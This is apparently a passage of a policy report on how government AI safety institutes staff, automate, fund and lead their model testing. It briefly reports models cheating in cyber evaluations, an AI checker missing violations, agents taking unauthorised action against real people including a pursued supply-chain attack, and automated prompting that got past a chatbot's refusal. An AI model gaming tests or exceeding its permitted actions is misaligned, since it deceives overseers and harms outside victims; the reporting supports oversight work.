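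In its early days, the British institute covered most of these subjects with few people. By May 2024, with just over 30 researchers, it had tested leading models for cyber, chemical and biological abilities, skill as agents and the strength of their safeguards, according to the AI Security Institute. It had also released Inspect, its software for running tests. But it had other staff besides these researchers for policy and administration. The models were also much weaker then, and testers could learn a lot from automatically scored questions.

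### What AI agents can take over

Some of this work no longer needs many people. When a chatbot refused to explain how to make anthrax, the British red team used an algorithm to send it thousands of prompts until one worked. In February 2026 the institute published an automated method for getting past the strongest safeguards. Its newer tools include optstop, which ends a test once the estimate is precise enough, and Transect, which helps people follow what an agent did and decide what to investigate.

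If AI agents ran and scored the tests, and each subject took four person-weeks per model instead of ten, the 396 person-weeks would cover about 25 models, more than the 20 released. If people had to spend another two person-weeks per subject checking the agents' work on each model, the institute could test about 16.

Evaluations are hard to run without people checking the results. In July 2026 the British institute reported that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber evaluations. A model that finds the answer in a stray file may get the same score as one that breaks into a network, and a person has to notice the difference. When the institute used GPT-6.2 Astra to check for cheating, it overlooked many violations.

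Agents also make more work for the staff who run tests. During a routine cyber evaluation in 2026, agents at the institute took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. In a later analysis, the institute described how Mythos 5 had pursued a supply-chain attack, which reaches its victims through software they depend on. The institute has since changed its security, but in October it still had more to do. A smaller institute could cause the kind of incident it was set up to prevent if it ran dozens of agents without enough engineers to contain them.

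Longer tests may also use up some of the savings. The institute found that models solve harder tasks when testers let them use more computing power, so a test with a low limit can underestimate what a determined attacker could do. An agent can run overnight without taking much of a tester's time, but someone still has to read the longer record.

Automation could therefore let thirty people run familiar tests on every major model, which they could not do by hand. It would help less with the other twelve jobs in the example, such as persuading a developer to grant access or explaining a result to a minister. Models may soon design good tests as well, but the institute would then rely on a company's model to choose the tests for that company's next model.

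### Ways round public pay scales

Governments have several ways to hire people they could not attract at ordinary civil service pay. One is an exemption from the usual pay rules, which lets an institute pay researchers more and still employ them directly. In Britain, an allowance for technical skill raises the maximum to £145,000 for everyone except senior leaders, but the government's pension contribution of 28.97 per cent applies only to base salary. Because the allowance is more than half of the top package, the contribution on that package is at most about £21,000, compared with about £42,000 if the whole package counted.

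In the United States, NIST can pay above the normal ceiling through special posts for senior scientists, or hire outside some of the usual federal rules. IFP recommends this for senior researchers and team leaders. In South Korea, ETRI could draw on its patent royalties.

Better pay doesn't speed up hiring. In GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government*, Peter Wallich, a former adviser at the British institute, said that rigid promotion rules frustrated staff and that standard interview panels could miss people with rare skills. Hiding applicants' names, which is meant to prevent bias, may also cause such people to be missed. The institute tried "Class Approvals", which allow quicker hiring but keep the interviews and oversight.

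A fixed-term post is often easier to approve than a permanent one. Britain can appoint someone without open competition for up to two years, and the EU can normally keep a contract agent for up to six. Two years may be enough for a researcher to help build one difficult test, but it is too short for staff who are expected to remember why the institute abandoned a test three years earlier.

Secondments can bring people in even faster. American universities and non-profits can lend staff to the government under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, and other agencies can lend employees while still paying their salaries. Britain and the United States have also agreed to exchange staff between their institutes. IFP treats such loans as a stopgap that would not be enough even for its cheaper version of CAISI.

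Institutes can use university contracts and grants to work with people who don't want a government job. Britain uses them too. In February 2026 its Alignment Project announced grants for 60 research projects, and total funding had reached £27 million. CAISI offers guest researcher arrangements and collaboration with non-profits, according to NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*. Guest researchers and grant holders can study general methods well, but they are poorly suited to urgent tests of unreleased models, as Canada's experience suggests.

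Congress could also create a NIST Foundation, a non-profit that would let companies and philanthropists pay for fellowships at places such as CAISI. The money would be flexible, but a fellow whose salary comes partly from an AI company should not test that company's models.

None of these routes solves the problem of security clearance. The British institute can hire technical staff of almost any nationality, but the usual clearances require at least two years of recent residence in the UK, and the highest usually requires ten. A researcher who moves from San Francisco to London can start testing immediately in a job that needs no clearance, but may not be allowed to see the intelligence that would make a cyber test more realistic.

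Exemptions look best for an institute's permanent core staff, because the researchers stay under its direction and nobody else can recall them. Loans suit sudden increases in work, and grants suit research that can be public. But better ways of bringing people in help only if an institute has vacancies. The British institute had no technical vacancies in November 2026, and NIST said CAISI's Agent Security team was "not hiring at this time".

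### Staff turnover

No institute appears to publish how many people leave each year. The British institute has lost several senior scientists, including Geoffrey Irving and Yarin Gal, a former research director. The Associated Press reported departures from CAISI but did not say how many. Many staff at the British institute turned down pay packages worth millions of dollars at AI companies. Some described their job to The New York Times as a government "tour of duty", which suggests that they expect to leave.

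Staff turnover would quickly affect a small institute. If testers stayed for two years on average, a team of 18 would lose nine a year. If each departure meant 13 weeks of lost work while the institute found and trained a replacement, it would lose 117 person-weeks a year, equal to nearly a third of its time for testing models. Paying a few long-serving engineers more than their colleagues might be cheaper than constant recruitment.

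### Directors and their backgrounds

Ten people have led the five institutes in the table below, including one acting and one interim head.

| Country | Head | Background | Time in post |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Elizabeth Kelly | Government official | About a year, until February 2025 |
| United States | Collin Burns | Company researcher | Four days in April 2026 |
| United States | Chris Fall | Official and research manager | Three months, until July 2026 |
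| United States | Arvind Raman (acting) | Director of NIST | Since July 2026 |
| United Kingdom | Oliver Ilott | Government official | From the founding until September 2025 |
| United Kingdom | Adam Beaumont (interim) | Intelligence official | About 11 months, until August 2026 |
| United Kingdom | Henry de Zoete | Government adviser and technology founder | Since August 2026 |
| South Korea | Kim Myung-joo | Academic | Since November 2024; term ends in November 2027 |
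| Japan | Akiko Murakami | Company data executive | Since February 2024 |
| Australia | Kate Conroy | Academic and government adviser | Since May 2026 |

Governments or their agencies chose all ten heads. In Britain and Australia the head works in a ministry. In the United States the Commerce Department chooses the head, though in practice the White House must approve. In Canada, however, CIFAR, a research organisation, chose the two professors who direct its programme.

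Ilott, the British institute's founding director, was promoted to run AI policy in the science ministry and now leads the prime minister's AI Taskforce, according to Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026). When the institute's staff find something alarming in a test, they can therefore take it to someone at the centre of government who already understands their work. Beaumont has returned to the intelligence agency GCHQ, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026), and can also help from there.

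But officials change jobs often. The international network's members elected Ilott in July 2025 as their next chair, starting in November, according to THE AI's *Oliver Ilott, Director of UK’s AISI, Elected as Next Chair*. By November, Beaumont had replaced him at the institute.

A director from academia has experience judging evidence and usually has no financial tie to a frontier developer. Kim in South Korea and Conroy in Australia also knew their countries' policy debates. A director who was a company researcher usually knows more about how developers build frontier models and can recruit former colleagues, but critics will question any result that favours the old employer.

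Ian Hogarth, the British institute's chair, is the only prominent investor in this group. He could talk to founders as someone who had invested in companies like theirs. He also sold an early stake in Anthropic after joining. Anthropic's value rose from about $4 billion at the start of 2023 to a possible $900 billion in May 2026, so he gave up a great deal of money. Few governments could expect many candidates to do the same.

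A director does not need every skill. De Zoete founded a company that helped people with their household bills, and he had advised the government on AI. He works with Nate Burnikell, who previously led the institute's technical research and evaluation teams, according to the government biography *Nate Burnikell*. In the United States, Paul Christiano, who once led work on aligning models at OpenAI, remained CAISI's head of AI safety while its directors changed. This division of labour seems sensible, provided the scientists can report results that are unwelcome to the director.

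### Hiring from the companies under test

Washington has also been inconsistent about ties to AI companies. Burns lost the top job partly over his ties to Anthropic, yet Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, holds a senior technical post at the same centre. Stricter rules may be justified for a director, who negotiates with all the companies and signs off the results. But a conflict of interest can matter just as much for a tester, who decides how thoroughly to probe a model before declaring it safe.

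A tester who has sold their shares in a former employer may still have friends there or want to prove a former boss wrong. In a large institute, colleagues can test that company's models instead. In the thirty-person example, each subject has four or five testers, so if two of the cyber testers came from OpenAI, only two or three could test OpenAI's models.

Conflicts of interest are harder to manage when they involve a future job rather than a past one. A tester on £145,000 may hope for an offer worth many times that from one of the companies, and does not have to disclose this hope. The institute could require staff to report job talks as soon as they begin and to stop testing that company's models. It could also make staff wait some months before joining a developer, though many good candidates would then refuse to work at the institute unless the government paid them during the wait.

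Refusing to hire from the companies would not remove the conflict of interest for testers who plan to join one later. The institute could instead have two testers from different backgrounds check each important result, and publish its senior staff's former employers. There should be similar openness about the post Murakami still holds at an insurer.

### Whether a fixed term protects a director

Kim is the only one of the ten with a published fixed term. He has served two of his three years and stayed through a change of government. In the same period, CAISI and its predecessor lost three directors. Korea's fixed term may have helped keep Kim in place, but there is no public sign that the new government wanted to remove him, so nobody knows whether the term would have prevented his removal.

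Murakami is a counterexample, because she has led the Japanese institute for longer than Kim has led the Korean one, although no fixed term for her has been announced. Japan's institute mostly writes guides and coordinates other bodies, so politicians have little reason to want a different head. We can learn little about protection from the British changes either, since Ilott left for a promotion and Beaumont was an interim director from the start.

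A fixed term can also weaken a director near its end. If Kim wants another term, he will need the support of the people whose programmes his institute may have to criticise. A single longer term, perhaps five years without renewal, would avoid this, but it would also keep a poor director in place for longer unless the rules allowed dismissal for serious failings. In the United States, limiting dismissal to such failings might not bind a president after *Trump v. Slaughter*.

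Only one of the ten heads was given a fixed term, and there is no known attempt to cut it short, so the evidence is too thin to show whether a fixed term protects a director from early dismissal. A term probably helps most where dismissing someone early would be embarrassing and a minister has to give reasons. Burns had no fixed term, and the president's advisers apparently hadn't agreed to his appointment before he started. His case suggests that a government should settle any objections before it announces a director.
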